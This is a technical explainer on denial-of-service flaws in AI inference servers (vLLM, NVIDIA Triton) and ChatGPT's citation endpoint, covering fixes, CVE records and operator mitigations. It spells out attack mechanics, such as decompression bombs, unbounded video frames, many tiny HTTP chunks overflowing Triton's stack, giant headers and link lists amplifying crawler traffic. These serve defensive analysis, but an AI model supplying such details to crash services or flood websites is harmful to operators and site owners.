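XGrammar's developers fixed the library in version 0.1.18 by adding a maximum cache size. vLLM, which had contained the flaw since version 0.6.5, adopted the limit in version 0.8.4. The default maximum is 512 megabytes, and the operator can change it. The OSV entry for XGrammar is dated 9 April 2025, and GitLab published the vLLM entry on 15 April.

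Unlike a limit on a request field, a limit on the grammar cache does not require the server to refuse requests, because the server can delete old grammars and compile them again if a client needs them. vLLM's optional cache for downloaded images and other media similarly deletes the least recently used files once it exceeds 5 gigabytes, and any file after 24 hours. A client who keeps sending new schemas may still push other users' grammars out of the grammar cache and slow their requests, but this is a much smaller problem than a crash. Limiting the cache also does not reduce the processor time needed to compile each new schema.

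vLLM's developers took a different approach with Outlines, another library for structured answers. Its cache is on disk and has no maximum, so they left it off by default. A comment in the code warns that the cache is unsafe on a server with potentially malicious users. An operator who turns it on for speed brings back the same flaw, with the disk filling up in place of the memory.

### Whether an attacker needs a login

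OSV's title for the n flaw describes it as "unauthenticated", meaning that an attacker doesn't need to log in, but the severity score in the same entry assumes that the attacker has low privileges, such as an ordinary user account. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System used for the entry, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, a flaw of this kind that an attacker can exploit over a network with low privileges scores 6.5, or medium.

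Assuming that the attacker needs a login lowers the score. OSV's *vllm API endpoints vulnerable to Denial of Service Attacks* (2026) covers a flaw in how vLLM handles oversized request headers. That flaw scored 7.5, or high, under the same assumptions except that the attacker needs no privileges. The best_of flaw scored 6.2 because Red Hat assumed an attacker on the same machine, expecting operators not to expose the server to a network. An organisation that repairs only flaws rated high would have put off fixing n and best_of, even if its own server was open to the internet.

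Both statements about n can be true, depending on the installation. vLLM has no API key (a password sent with each request) unless the operator sets one. Without a key, anyone who can reach the server can choose n, so "unauthenticated" is correct. With a key, an attacker needs it for the usual chat address, but some other addresses on the server stay open, including one that offers the same text generation. The template flaw also affected the address for tokenizing text, which vLLM's security guide lists as needing no key. Red Hat's assumption that an attacker must already have legitimate access is therefore too optimistic for a server that outsiders can reach directly.

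A reverse proxy can make the lower score accurate if it requires a login for every request and blocks the addresses that users don't need. How much protection this gives depends on who can get an account. On a company's internal server, an attacker would have to be an employee or steal an employee's login. On a public service with free registration, anyone with an email address can get the "low privileges" that the lower score is based on.

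Exposure also depends on which program writes the JSON. A public chat website with no login may still be safe from the n flaw if its own software builds each request and takes only the message text from the visitor, who then cannot set n, add template options or supply a schema. But some services forward the visitor's JSON to vLLM unchanged and add their own key, so the model server receives a correctly authenticated request with fields that a stranger filled in. OSV lists hosting platforms that forward requests without strict checks among those affected.

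## Images, audio and video checked too late in vLLM

Many models that run on vLLM accept images, audio and video as well as text. A client can put these files inside the JSON request, upload them separately or send links to them. In 2026, vLLM's developers fixed several flaws in the code that receives them. One flaw let a request contain any number of video frames. Another made the server enforce its limit on audio file size only after loading the whole file into memory.

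### Why the size of an upload says little about memory

Decoding turns a picture into three numbers per pixel and an audio recording into tens of thousands of numbers per second, however small the compressed file. Repetitive content compresses more, so the file for a blank picture is a small fraction of the size of one for a detailed photograph with the same dimensions. A file made to be small when compressed and huge once decoded is called a decompression bomb.

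vLLM's address for turning speech into text accepted such files. It refused audio files above 25 MB but did not limit their decoded size. The security company Corgea, in *vLLM: OOM Denial of Service via Audio Decompression Bomb*, describes a file within the limit, in the common Opus format, that held about 8.7 hours of sound. Decoding it produced about 5.7 GB of data. The server then joined the decoded pieces into one array, which required a second copy, and memory use peaked at about 14.9 GB. Two copies explain 11.4 GB of that, and Corgea doesn't account for the rest. The summary in OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) gives 14.9 GB as the size of the decoded audio, which confuses the recording with the peak.

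vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.23.1rc0 and now limits the decoded duration of audio. A lower limit on file size would have been a poor fix. This file grew to about 230 times its size when decoded, so keeping the decoded audio below 256 MB would have required an upload limit of about 1.1 MB, which an ordinary MP3 file reaches after little more than a minute.

### A video field that accepted any number of frames

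CVE-2026-5497 concerns vLLM's video field, which accepts either an ordinary video file or a comma-separated series of base64-encoded JPEG images that vLLM treats as frames. By default, the server took 32 frames from a video file. Corgea's *vLLM: Denial of Service via Unbounded Frame Count in video/jpeg Base64 Processing* explains that the code for JPEG series ignored this limit and decoded every image, so one request with thousands of frames could crash the server.

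A frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes 921,600 bytes at three bytes per pixel, so 5,000 frames take 4.6 GB. The code then combined the frames into a single array, which needed a second copy and brought the total to about 9.2 GB. Corgea puts the compressed size of the 5,000 frames at about 100 KB, but this can't be right, because it would leave 20 bytes per frame and a JPEG header alone normally takes more than 100. A more realistic size for a plain frame is 2 to 4 KB, which would make the request at least 10 MB. A reverse proxy that refused request bodies above a few megabytes would therefore have given some protection.

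The flaw has two CVE numbers because two organisations registered it separately. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) covers CVE-2026-34755, which dates from April and has a severity score of 6.5. MITRE's *Unbounded Frame Count in video/jpeg Base64 Data URL Processing Leads to OOM* (2026) is the record for CVE-2026-5497, which followed on 11 June with a score of 7.5. Only the lower score is based on an attacker needing an account. Both CVE numbers refer to the same code change, which vLLM released in version 0.19.0 along with the maximum for n.

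The records also differ on the first affected version, which is 0.7.0 in the April entry and 0.8.0 in the June one. In a note attached to MITRE's record, Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards. The American cybersecurity agency CISA adds that a demonstration of the attack exists.

vLLM's video code from November 2026 keeps the first 32 pictures in a series and drops the rest before decoding any of them. An operator can choose another number or remove the limit.

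Limiting the number of frames alone does not limit memory, because each frame can be large. At vLLM's maximum picture size, explained below, 32 frames would take about 17 GB, or 34 GB with the second copy. The November code also supports a budget for decoded data. It counts a video file's frames against the budget before decoding them, so a sample that is too large fails before it takes up the memory.

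Clients could also override some media settings in their requests, including the number of frames, much as they could replace the server's template settings. According to vLLM's October 2026 security guide, the server now rejects such overrides by default. Operators who trust all their clients can re-enable these overrides.

### An audio limit applied after loading the file

OSV's *GHSA-v82g-2437-67m2* (2026) describes the late check on audio uploads, a flaw also listed as CVE-2026-55646. vLLM's documented limit for audio files was 25 MB, and the server did reject larger files. But the code for both speech-to-text endpoints, transcription and translation, read the entire upload into memory before a later function compared its size with the limit. A client that sent a 10 GB file made the server allocate 10 GB before rejecting the file.

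GitLab's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) lists versions from 0.22.0 until the fix in 0.24.0 as affected. Older versions may have had the flaw too, since the reporter had checked only the development version and did not know when the flaw began. Corgea's entry on the Opus file reports a test on version 0.19.0 and shows a size check that also measured data already in memory.

The evidence for the effect is weaker than for the Opus file. The reporter used a program to inspect vLLM's source code but did not send a large file to a running server. This establishes the order of the steps, but not how large an upload a typical installation could handle. OSV scores the flaw at 6.5 and notes that an attacker needs access to a server with a speech model.

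vLLM's fix is a new upload function that checks the file size twice. It first rejects the file if the web framework reports a size above the limit. It then reads the file in small pieces and stops as soon as their total exceeds the limit, in case the reported size is missing or wrong. An accepted file briefly needs about 52 MB because the function joins the pieces into a second copy.

Even this check comes after the server has received the file, because FastAPI, the framework vLLM uses, normally receives the complete upload before it runs vLLM's function. FastAPI also moves uploads above a small size into a temporary file on disk. A huge upload can therefore still use up network capacity and disk space. A size limit in the reverse proxy can stop it earlier, and OSV mentions this protection for servers without the fix.

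The video code needed a new limit, while the audio code needed to apply its existing limit earlier. The audio flaw was probably harder to notice, because an operator who tested the limit with a 30 MB file would have received the correct error and concluded that it worked. Finding the flaw required measuring memory during the upload or reading the code in execution order.

The 25 MB check ran before decoding, so it limited the size of files that reached the decoder, but not the memory used to hold the upload. vLLM also had a 30-second limit on the audio clips it passes to the model, but applied it only after decoding the whole recording, so that limit could not prevent the 14.9 GB peak.

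### How much memory the present defaults allow

vLLM's image limit is in the right place. vLLM's code reads the width and height from the file, multiplies them and refuses the picture if the result is above 178,956,970 pixels. It does this before unpacking the picture. The limit equals the one at which Pillow, the Python library that vLLM uses for images, refuses pictures by itself. So the default adds little protection until an operator lowers it.

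The security guide gives about 680 MB "for RGB" as the memory needed for a picture at the limit. This is probably a fair estimate. RGB has three bytes of colour per pixel, but Pillow stores each pixel in four bytes and leaves one unused, so the picture takes 716 MB, or 683 MB if a megabyte means 1,048,576 bytes. The array that the server later makes from the picture can use three bytes per pixel, which comes to 537 MB.

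These figures are for one picture. vLLM accepts up to 999 items of each kind of media per prompt unless the model's own software sets a lower number. If the server holds all the decoded pictures at the same time, the memory adds up as follows:

| Pictures at the pixel limit | Three bytes per pixel | Four bytes per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 537 MB | 716 MB |
| 10 in one request | 5.4 GB | 7.2 GB |
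| 10 in each of 8 simultaneous requests | 43 GB | 57 GB |
| 999 in one request | 536 GB | 715 GB |

The last row is an extreme case, since few models can use so many pictures, but a check on prompt length doesn't help if it runs after decoding. Copies can use even more memory. For example, when the server converts a picture with transparent areas to RGB, it needs both versions in memory, about 1.4 GB at the limit. vLLM decodes media in separate threads, so a large picture doesn't block the event loop as the template flaw did, but the decoded pictures still take up memory.

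An operator can calculate a pixel limit from the available memory. If a server has 32 GB for images and handles 16 requests at once, with up to 4 images each, it has 500 MB per image. At 8 bytes per pixel for two copies, the limit should be about 62 million pixels, roughly a third of the default. This calculation works only if the operator also enforces the limits on images per request and on simultaneous requests.

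For audio, the 25 MB limit applies to the compressed file and the 600-second limit to the decoded sound. vLLM uses four bytes per sample, so ten minutes of audio at 48,000 samples per second takes 115 MB in mono and 230 MB in stereo. At 192,000 samples per second, ten minutes of stereo would take 922 MB, so a limit on duration alone still allows heavy memory use.

The duration limit could also be bypassed. A program can calculate a recording's length by dividing the number of samples by the sampling rate in the file's header, so whoever makes the file can make a long recording look short by entering a falsely high rate. The October guide therefore lists another limit, of 256 MiB (268 MB), on the memory used to decode one recording. Even with that limit, eight simultaneous requests with one recording each could take about 2.1 GB, plus any copies.

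The same guide describes limits on embeddings, which are media that a client has already converted into the numbers a model uses. A client can send embeddings in a compact form that leaves out the zeros and states the full dimensions separately. According to the guide, a few hundred bytes in this form can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now checks the stated dimensions before expanding the data and refuses anything that would exceed 2 GiB. It accepts embeddings only if the operator has turned them on.

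### Files the server downloads from links

When a client sends a link, the request contains only the address, so limiting the size of the request body doesn't limit the size of the linked file. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-37237* (2026) reports that vLLM up to version 0.17.0 downloaded linked images and audio without a maximum size. A download timeout is a weak substitute because a server on a 10-gigabit connection can receive about 6 GB in 5 seconds.

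At least one version after 0.17.0 probably had this flaw too. An earlier edition of vLLM's security guide, which already included the 600-second limit from the summer of 2026, sets no maximum download size and warns that links can make the server fetch "unbounded amounts of data". The October edition sets a maximum of 256 MB per file, and the server stops larger downloads partway.

Ten links in one request can still make the server download 2.6 GB before decoding starts. Without a limit on the number of links, which ChatGPT's endpoint once lacked, one request can cause even more work. The server rejects linked audio files above 25 MB before decoding them, but the general download limit lets it fetch up to 256 MB first. The audio size check therefore still comes too late, though the download limit now caps the waste.

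Operators can also restrict vLLM's media downloads to a list of domains. The list is empty by default, which allows every domain. vLLM compares the full host name, so operators have to list each subdomain separately. The developers introduced the list mainly to prevent a different attack. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* describes how a client could send a link to a database or another internal service that outsiders cannot reach, and the server would contact it on the client's behalf.

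The list helps against large downloads, but it doesn't limit their size. The guide's example allows upload.wikimedia.org and github.com, and the public can upload files to both. An allowed site can also redirect the server to a different one, so the guide suggests turning redirects off. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* reports that an earlier protection failed because vLLM checked links with one library and downloaded them with another, and the two parsed some addresses differently.

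Other model servers have had the same problems. SecureLayer7's *mistral.rs* reports that the mistral.rs server downloaded linked media with no limit on size or time. The server also saved every frame of a video to disk, so a three-minute video at 60 frames per second produced about 10,800 image files.

### What the limits cost legitimate users

The image limit affects few people. Most phone photographs have between 12 and 50 million pixels, though some phones can take 200-million-pixel pictures, which vLLM refuses. Scanned tissue slides and satellite images can be far larger. Users can shrink these or cut them into tiles, but shrinking loses detail, and a model that processes one tile at a time may miss how the parts relate.

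The audio limits are much tighter. A user has to split an hour-long meeting into at least six parts to stay within the 600-second limit, and a cut in the middle of a sentence can cause transcription errors. Uncompressed CD-quality audio reaches the 25 MB limit after about two and a half minutes. A stereo recording at 96,000 samples per second reaches the decoded-memory limit in less than six minutes. Operators who transcribe long recordings for known customers have good reason to raise these limits if they have enough memory.

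Changing the settings requires some care because the effect of 0 varies. It removes the pixel, audio or embedding limit, but turns pictures off when used as the number of pictures per prompt. A limit of 0 video frames causes an error for a picture series.

Users may not notice the limit with video, because a program that sends a series of 100 frames gets an answer based on the first 32 and no error message. At one frame per second, the model receives only the first 32 seconds, so a question about the ending may get a confident wrong answer. An error would be more inconvenient, but the user would know to send fewer frames, spread over the whole video.

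## Oversized HTTP requests in Triton and vLLM

A server can also fail before it has looked at any input meant for the model. Every HTTP request starts with headers, short lines that give details such as the format of the content or the client's password. Most requests to a model also have a body, which holds the content. The server's networking code has to collect both before the rest of the program can check them. In August 2025, NVIDIA released a fix for a flaw in how its Triton server handled bodies, and vLLM's developers released one for a flaw in how vLLM handled headers.

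### How a 3 MB request crashed Triton

Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source software for running many kinds of models, from image classifiers to language models. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*, a blog post by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes two flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, that let a client crash Triton with a single request.

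A client normally states the size of the body in a header. If it doesn't know the size yet, perhaps because it is still recording audio, it can use chunked transfer, which sends the body in pieces that each start with their own length. The HTTP standard sets no limit on the number of pieces.

Triton's networking library, libevent, stores a request body as a list of segments. Before reading the body, Triton got the number of segments from libevent and reserved 16 bytes for each, enough to record its location and length. An ordinary request has one segment. The number of segments can differ from the number of chunks sent, because it depends on how libevent stores the data, but the two numbers matched when the engineer sent a very large number of tiny chunks.

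A chunk with one byte of content takes 6 bytes in all, because its length and the line endings take up the other five. The arithmetic for a 3 MB request is therefore:

3,000,000 bytes ÷ 6 bytes per chunk = 500,000 chunks

500,000 chunks × 16 bytes = 8,000,000 bytes of notes

A request slightly above 3 MB was enough to crash Triton because the server reserved eight megabytes for it on the stack, a small region of memory where each thread keeps the temporary values of the functions it is running. On Linux the stack is normally 8 MiB, or about 8.4 million bytes, and other functions already occupy part of it. The reservation therefore overflowed the stack, and the operating system stopped the program. This could happen while hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary memory were free, so adding memory would not have helped, and a low-memory alarm would not have gone off.

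The crash ended every request in progress for every model in that Triton process. The faulty code handled ordinary inference requests as well as administrative ones, such as loading a model, and most of the endpoints that received them required no login by default. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* describes an option to require separate credentials for different groups of functions. This can block outsiders from the administrative functions, but every customer still needs access to inference.

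### Why the flaw got a score of 9.8

Both Triton flaws scored 9.8 out of 10, although Trail of Bits demonstrated only a crash. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) states that the flaws might also let an attacker run code on the server, read its data or change it.

The reason is that Triton reserved the memory with a function called alloca, which moves the boundary of the stack by the requested amount without checking whether there is room. If there isn't, the program usually touches a protected area just past the end of the stack and crashes. But a large enough request can move the boundary past that area into memory that the program uses for something else, such as another thread's stack. The program then overwrites the data there, which may include the addresses that determine which instruction the processor runs next. An attacker who controlled those addresses could take over the server.

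The engineer tried to do this with a program that sent Triton different arrangements of chunks, recorded each crash and restarted the server. Some attempts gave partial influence over the memory, but none led to running code. The post still calls code execution realistic and points to another Triton flaw, CVE-2025-23334, found by the security company Wiz. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* explains that Wiz combined three different flaws, starting with an error message that revealed the name of an internal memory area. This is fairly weak support for the post's claim, because Wiz showed that attackers could take over a Triton server but not that they could do it with chunks.

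If a crash were the only possible effect and everything else were the same, the score would have been 7.5. NVIDIA's caution is reasonable, because one engineer's failure to find a method doesn't rule one out. In the same bulletin, NVIDIA lists three other flaws in which an invalid request crashes Triton, one of them by making it reserve too much memory, and mentions only denial of service for those. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23310* (2025) includes a CISA assessment from 6 August 2025, two days after the fix, that records no known exploitation.

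### From a search for risky code to a repair

The engineer found the flaws in their first month at the company, during a training exercise in running static analysis tools on an open-source project. These tools search source code for risky patterns without running it. A public rule for one of them, Semgrep, flags uses of alloca, and it found several in Triton's HTTP code and in the code for Amazon's SageMaker service.

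At first the engineer considered the finding mostly theoretical, because the number of segments was normally 1 and sending a larger body did not reliably raise it. The engineer reconsidered because chunked transfer could raise the number, and a test on a running server confirmed the crash. The evidence is therefore stronger than for vLLM's late audio check, where the reporter had only inspected the code. At least one of the Triton flaws had been in the code for more than five years, so the importance of the pattern was easy to miss, even though a tool could readily find it.

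NVIDIA fixed both flaws in release 25.07 on 4 August 2025. Triton now reserves space for the notes on the heap, the large pool of memory where programs keep most of their data, and returns an error if it cannot. NVIDIA also added tests to catch the same mistake in future versions.

This removes the danger of overwriting other data, and 8 MB on the heap is harmless. But memory use still grows with the number of chunks. If nothing else blocked a 3 GB body of one-byte chunks, the notes alone would take 8 GB, and libevent would need more memory for the segments. The new error message may not help then, because Linux often grants a program more memory than the machine has and kills the program when it tries to use that memory.

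An admission cap on the number of chunks would have limited the quantity that caused the problem, and it need not block legitimate requests. A 25 MB file sent in 64 KB pieces has about 380 chunks, well under a limit of 10,000, and the notes for 10,000 segments take only 160 KB.

### Headers of any size in vLLM

OSV's *CVE-2025-48956* (2025) reports that a single request with an extremely large header could use up the memory of any vLLM server from version 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1. The attack required no chunks or body. The full advisory, which OSV reproduces, gives the example of a 5.8 GB X-Forwarded-For header. Proxies use this header to record a visitor's network address, which normally takes a few dozen bytes.

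To exploit the vLLM flaw, an attacker has to send roughly one byte for each byte of memory used. Sending 5.8 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 46 seconds, while sending the 3 MB needed for Triton takes a fortieth of a second. The vLLM flaw therefore takes more data and time to exploit and is easier to notice in network traffic.

Requiring a login does not help, because the client sends its key in a header, and the server has to read the headers to find it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* accordingly rates the flaw important, one level above its rating for the template flaw, and warns that the service may need a manual restart. Red Hat logged the problem on 12 June 2025, ten weeks before the public record appeared on 21 August.

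vLLM's start-up code from just before the fix set no header limits. The fixed version has two, a maximum of 4 MB for an incomplete "event" and a maximum of 256 headers. vLLM's documentation says that the first covers a header or a body, which could mislead an operator into thinking that it limits uploads. The number goes to h11, a library that parses HTTP. h11's *API documentation* explains that in practice the setting mostly limits the first line of the request and the headers together. h11 hands over a body piece by piece as it arrives, so a 25 MB recording never counts as one incomplete event.

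The fix may not work on every server. vLLM runs on the web server Uvicorn, which can parse HTTP with h11 or with a faster library, httptools. Uvicorn's *Settings* states that the size limit is available only for h11, where it is 16 KB by default. An older vLLM server using h11 should therefore have already refused the giant header, which suggests that the flaw affected servers using httptools. Uvicorn chooses httptools automatically if it is installed.

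vLLM's start-up code from August 2026 sets the limits for h11 but does not itself select h11. Unless another part of vLLM does, the size limit has no effect on servers with httptools, and on servers with h11 it is 256 times as high as Uvicorn's default. Uvicorn's settings also include no maximum number of headers, so it is unclear what enforces vLLM's limit of 256. OSV lists the flaw as fixed, and the vLLM developers may have dealt with the choice of parser elsewhere. An operator can check by sending a header slightly above 4 MB to a test server and seeing whether it returns an error.

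### Which limits would have stopped the two requests

A limit on the total size of the body would have stopped the Triton request, but the right value depends on whether the limit counts every byte received or only the content. If it counts every byte, it has to be below 3 MB. A 1 MB limit would allow about 167,000 tiny chunks, whose notes fill only a third of the stack. If it counts only the content, without the chunk lengths and line endings, the dangerous request measures 500 KB. A 1 MB limit would allow a million chunks and 16 MB of notes, twice the size of the stack.

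A limit on body size would not have stopped the vLLM request, because all of the data was in a header. The table assumes that the chunks reach Triton unchanged and that the limit applies before the server stores the data.

| Limit | Triton's 3 MB chunked body | vLLM's 5.8 GB header |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB body, counting every byte | Refused | No effect |
| 1 MB body, counting only content | Accepted | No effect |
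| 12 MB body | Accepted | No effect |
| 32 KB for all headers together | No effect | Refused |
| 256 headers | No effect | No effect |

The 12 MB in the third row is Huawei Cloud's limit for requests that reach a customer's model through its gateway, as given in *What Is the Maximum Size of a Prediction Request Body?* Model endpoints need such high limits because clients send pictures and sound. Even the numeric input to an image classifier can exceed 3 MB. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours takes about 600 KB at four bytes per number, so a batch of eight takes 4.8 MB. Another model server, Mosec, had a fixed limit of 10 MB, and a user who needed to send larger arrays asked the developers on GitHub to make it adjustable. A body limit low enough to protect the old Triton would have been impractical for many of its users.

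Legitimate HTTP headers rarely exceed a few kilobytes. The widely used reverse proxy nginx limits a request's headers to 32 KB in total by default, according to GetPageSpeed, which publishes nginx add-ons. vLLM allows 4 MB. A thousand simultaneous connections could hold about 4 GB of unfinished headers under vLLM's limit, compared with 33 MB under nginx's.

A limit on the number of headers protects against requests with many small headers. GetPageSpeed points out that thousands of tiny headers fit into 32 KB and that the server has to process each one separately. Some proxies can also enforce such a limit. The documentation of kgateway, which is based on the proxy Envoy, shows how to set a maximum, above which the client receives an error.

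### Limits in the proxy and in the server

For servers without the vLLM fix, Red Hat recommends a reverse proxy with strict header limits. The proxy rejects requests with oversized headers before any part of them reaches vLLM, whichever library vLLM uses to parse HTTP. Red Hat also suggests limiting the memory of the container or virtual machine. This protects other programs on the same computer, but vLLM would still crash, probably sooner.

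A proxy can also protect against the chunk flaw without rejecting any requests. By default, nginx collects the whole body and then forwards it with its total size stated, so Triton would receive 500 KB of ordinary data. An operator who turns this buffering off, perhaps to pass on long uploads without delay, loses the protection, so knowing that a server was behind nginx is not enough to judge whether it was safe.

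A vLLM operator depends largely on the proxy to limit the total size of a JSON body, since Uvicorn has no setting for it. Uvicorn pauses the connection when too much unread data builds up, but FastAPI keeps reading until it has the complete JSON text, so the pause does not limit the total.

A proxy can also apply its limits too late. Gunicorn (2026), a Python web server that can be used in place of Uvicorn, reports a fix for a similar mistake in its own code. The server limited the length of a header and of the line that states a chunk's size, but it checked those limits only after the line had ended, so a client that never ended the line could make the server keep storing data. A test that measures a proxy's memory while a long header arrives is therefore stronger evidence of protection than a maximum in its configuration file.

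The proxy's limits don't apply if an attacker can connect to the model server directly. This can happen when an operator opens the server's port for testing and forgets to close it, or when an attacker controls another machine on the same internal network. By default, Uvicorn accepts connections only from its own computer, but a server in a container usually has to accept them from outside. TechRepublic notes that a simple internet search can find exposed Triton servers. A firewall rule that lets only the proxy connect to the model server prevents this direct access. If the proxy and the model server run on the same computer, Uvicorn can instead listen on a Unix domain socket, a file-like connection point that other computers cannot reach over the network.

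## The ChatGPT endpoint that accepted unlimited links

The oversized requests to Triton and vLLM crashed the servers that received them. In January 2025, the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch disclosed a ChatGPT flaw that could instead do most of the harm to someone else's website. Anyone could send OpenAI a list of links, and OpenAI's servers would fetch every one, even if thousands of them led to the same site.

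The list went to an endpoint that supports ChatGPT's citations. When ChatGPT cites web pages, the user's browser sends the pages' addresses to this endpoint and gets back a short description of each. Flesch, who posts as bflesch on the discussion site Hacker News, said the endpoint basically fetched page titles. He found the flaw in about ten minutes by watching the requests his browser sent while he used ChatGPT.

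### How one request became thousands

A client first sent one HTTP request containing a list of links, with no login required. In an advisory reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025), Flesch explains that OpenAI set no maximum number of links. At about 60 bytes each, 5,000 links take up roughly 300 KB, so even a 1 MB limit on the request body would have let them through.

OpenAI's software then failed to recognise links that led to the same site. Flesch noticed that a cache later in the process removed duplicates, but nothing checked the list itself for them. A cache normally compares whole addresses, so any number of links to one site can get past it if their addresses differ, for instance in the page name.

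OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, sent one request for each link. It ran on many machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, sent the requests largely at the same time, and did not limit how many went to one site. For each request, the target had to accept a connection, usually negotiate encryption, and produce a page or an error message.

Flesch tested the crawler with a file of several gigabytes and found that each fetch could also download up to 10 MB. That is far more than is needed to read a page's title, which is normally near the start of the page. If the crawler fetched 5,000 ordinary pages of 100 KB each, the target would send 500 MB in response to the attacker's 300 KB. At 10 MB per fetch, it would send 50 GB.

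Security specialists call such traffic reflected, because it reaches the victim through a third party, and amplified, because the third party sends more than it received. According to *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* (2015), a survey of these attacks, the volume reaching a victim depends on the bandwidth between attacker and amplifier, the bandwidth between amplifier and victim, and the amplification factor. An attacker with a slow home connection could therefore have used the capacity of a large cloud service against a victim.

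In the older form of reflection, the attacker forges the sender's address on a request so that the reply goes to the victim. *Botnet-based Distributed Denial of Service (DDoS) Attacks on Web Servers* (2012) describes how this hides the attacker, since the victim sees only the addresses of innocent third parties. The ChatGPT flaw hid the attacker in the same way, but the attacker named the victim in the list of links and didn't need to forge an address, so network filters that catch forged addresses would not have helped. Attack-for-hire services had earlier misused WordPress and Joomla websites to send web requests to their targets, according to *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015).

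### What Flesch tested and what others inferred

In his published demonstration, Flesch sent one request with 50 links, all to his own server. He reported that the crawler's requests arrived within the same second. The four log lines in his advisory show requests from three Azure addresses, which confirms that several machines took part. The lines give the date but not the time of day, so they can't confirm how close together the requests were.

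The figure of 5,000 also comes from Flesch, who wrote on Hacker News that one request could trigger 5,000 from the crawler. He said he had not tested the limits because he might have harmed OpenAI, and he didn't answer in the thread when another commenter asked where the number came from. The figure is plausible, since he found nothing that would have stopped a longer list, but OpenAI may have had a limit that 50 links were too few to reach.

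News reports then converted this count into a rate. Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025) quotes the technology site The Register's range of 20 to 5,000 or more requests per second. (DDoS stands for distributed denial of service, a flood from many machines at once.) Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks* (2025) repeated the upper figure. Nobody published a measured rate, which would depend on how often the attacker sent a new list and how quickly OpenAI's machines processed it.

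Whether 5,000 requests would take down a website depends on the site. A server that only sends stored files might handle them in a second or two. A small online shop's server that needs 50 milliseconds of processor time to build each page would take 250 seconds, or about a minute with four processor cores. In 2025, the web delivery company Fastly observed AI programs fetching pages at up to 39,000 requests a minute, which it considered enough to overwhelm unprotected sites. Eight lists of 5,000 links per minute would have exceeded that rate.

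Some headlines went well beyond the evidence. TechRadar's *ChatGPT security flaw could open the gate for devastating cyberattack, expert warns* relies on the same advisory, in which Flesch wrote only that the connections "might overwhelm" a website. GBHackers' *ChatGPT Crawler Vulnerability Abused to Trigger Reflexive DDoS Attacks* implies real attacks but describes only what attackers could do. The closest thing to a victim report is a Hacker News comment by a site owner who thought "something like this" had recently hit one of their sites but gave no logs.

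Another claim, that a firewall could not stop the requests, is partly right. Flesch observed that the crawler kept trying to connect after he blocked it, because a failed connection did not make it cancel the remaining fetches. A firewall would still have prevented the server from building pages for those requests, though the connection attempts would have used some of its network capacity.

### Why one limit would not have been enough

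SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) lists the fixes Flesch recommended: a maximum number of links, a filter for duplicates and rate limits. A rate limit can apply to the sender or to the destination, with very different effects.

Suppose each sender makes 60 requests a minute, each with 5,000 links to different pages of one website. The table gives the most fetches the site could receive per minute if OpenAI's servers could keep up.

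| Limit in force | One sender | 100 senders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 30,000,000 |
| 20 links per request | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| One fetch per site in each request | 60 | 6,000 |
| 10 requests per minute per sender | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 60 fetches per minute per destination | 60 | 60 |
| All four | 10 | 60 |

Qrator suggests an admission cap of 10 or 20 links per request. A cap of 20 reduces the amplification from 5,000 to 20, but an attacker can spread the links over more requests. One Hacker News commenter wondered whether a complex question might lead ChatGPT to cite hundreds of pages. In that case, the browser could send the links in several batches.

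Recognising repeated sites is hard because the software has to decide what counts as one site. If it compares whole addresses, it misses repeats that differ only in the page name. If it compares host names, such as www.example.org, it misses repeats that one operator runs under many names. 404 Media's *Developer creates infinite maze to trap AI crawlers in* mentions a joke website of billions of linked single-page sites, which a different OpenAI crawler fetched more than 3 million times in one day. 404 Media's *OpenAI training bot crawls world's lamest content farm 3 million times* reports that 1.8 million of those fetches were for robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to avoid certain pages. Crawlers normally fetch this file once per host name, so OpenAI's crawler probably treated the single-page sites as separate.

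The crawler also followed redirects, according to a further comment by bflesch, so links to many different sites could all have ended at the same one. Checking the original list can't detect this, so the crawler has to repeat the check at every redirect. The filter also can't simply discard repeated links to the same site, because a legitimate answer may cite five articles from one newspaper. Fetching those articles one after another would keep all the titles without a burst of traffic.

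A rate limit per sender has to count links, because counting requests would again ignore how much work each request causes. Even then, an attacker can get around the limit by using many network addresses, since the endpoint required no login and had little else to distinguish senders. Requiring an account would have made this more work, but anyone can open a ChatGPT account for free.

Only a limit per destination protects the website regardless of how many senders there are or how many links each one submits. It works only if all the crawler's machines share one count. Dataconomy reports that a target would see requests from about 20 addresses at once. If each address were a separate machine with its own limit of 60 fetches a minute, together they could make 1,200 a minute.

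However, this limit does not protect OpenAI. A list of 5,000 links to 5,000 different sites would not trigger it, and if the server queues surplus links, the queue can fill the server's memory. An attacker could also use up a site's allowance, which would stop other ChatGPT users from getting titles from that site for a while, though this would do much less harm than an outage.

Like the filter for repeats, the limit has difficulty with host names. Counting by network address would catch many host names on one machine, but thousands of unrelated websites can share the addresses of a content delivery network such as Cloudflare. The crawler could apply a low limit to each host name and a higher one to each network address.

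### From the first report to the disabled endpoint

Flesch spent about a week trying to reach someone who would act. He reported the flaw through BugCrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, and wrote to OpenAI's security, privacy and support addresses and to its engineers on GitHub. The security mailbox was no longer in use, and the other two addresses sent replies that he believed an AI had written. He also reported the flaw to Microsoft, whose security team closed the cases within about half an hour, and to Cloudflare, whose servers sit between users and ChatGPT. Cloudflare's report reviewers classed the report as informative and did not pass it on.

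By 10 January, the date on Flesch's advisory, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had acknowledged the problem. He published the advisory while the flaw was still open and included a demonstration program with deliberate errors, so that people could not simply copy and run it.

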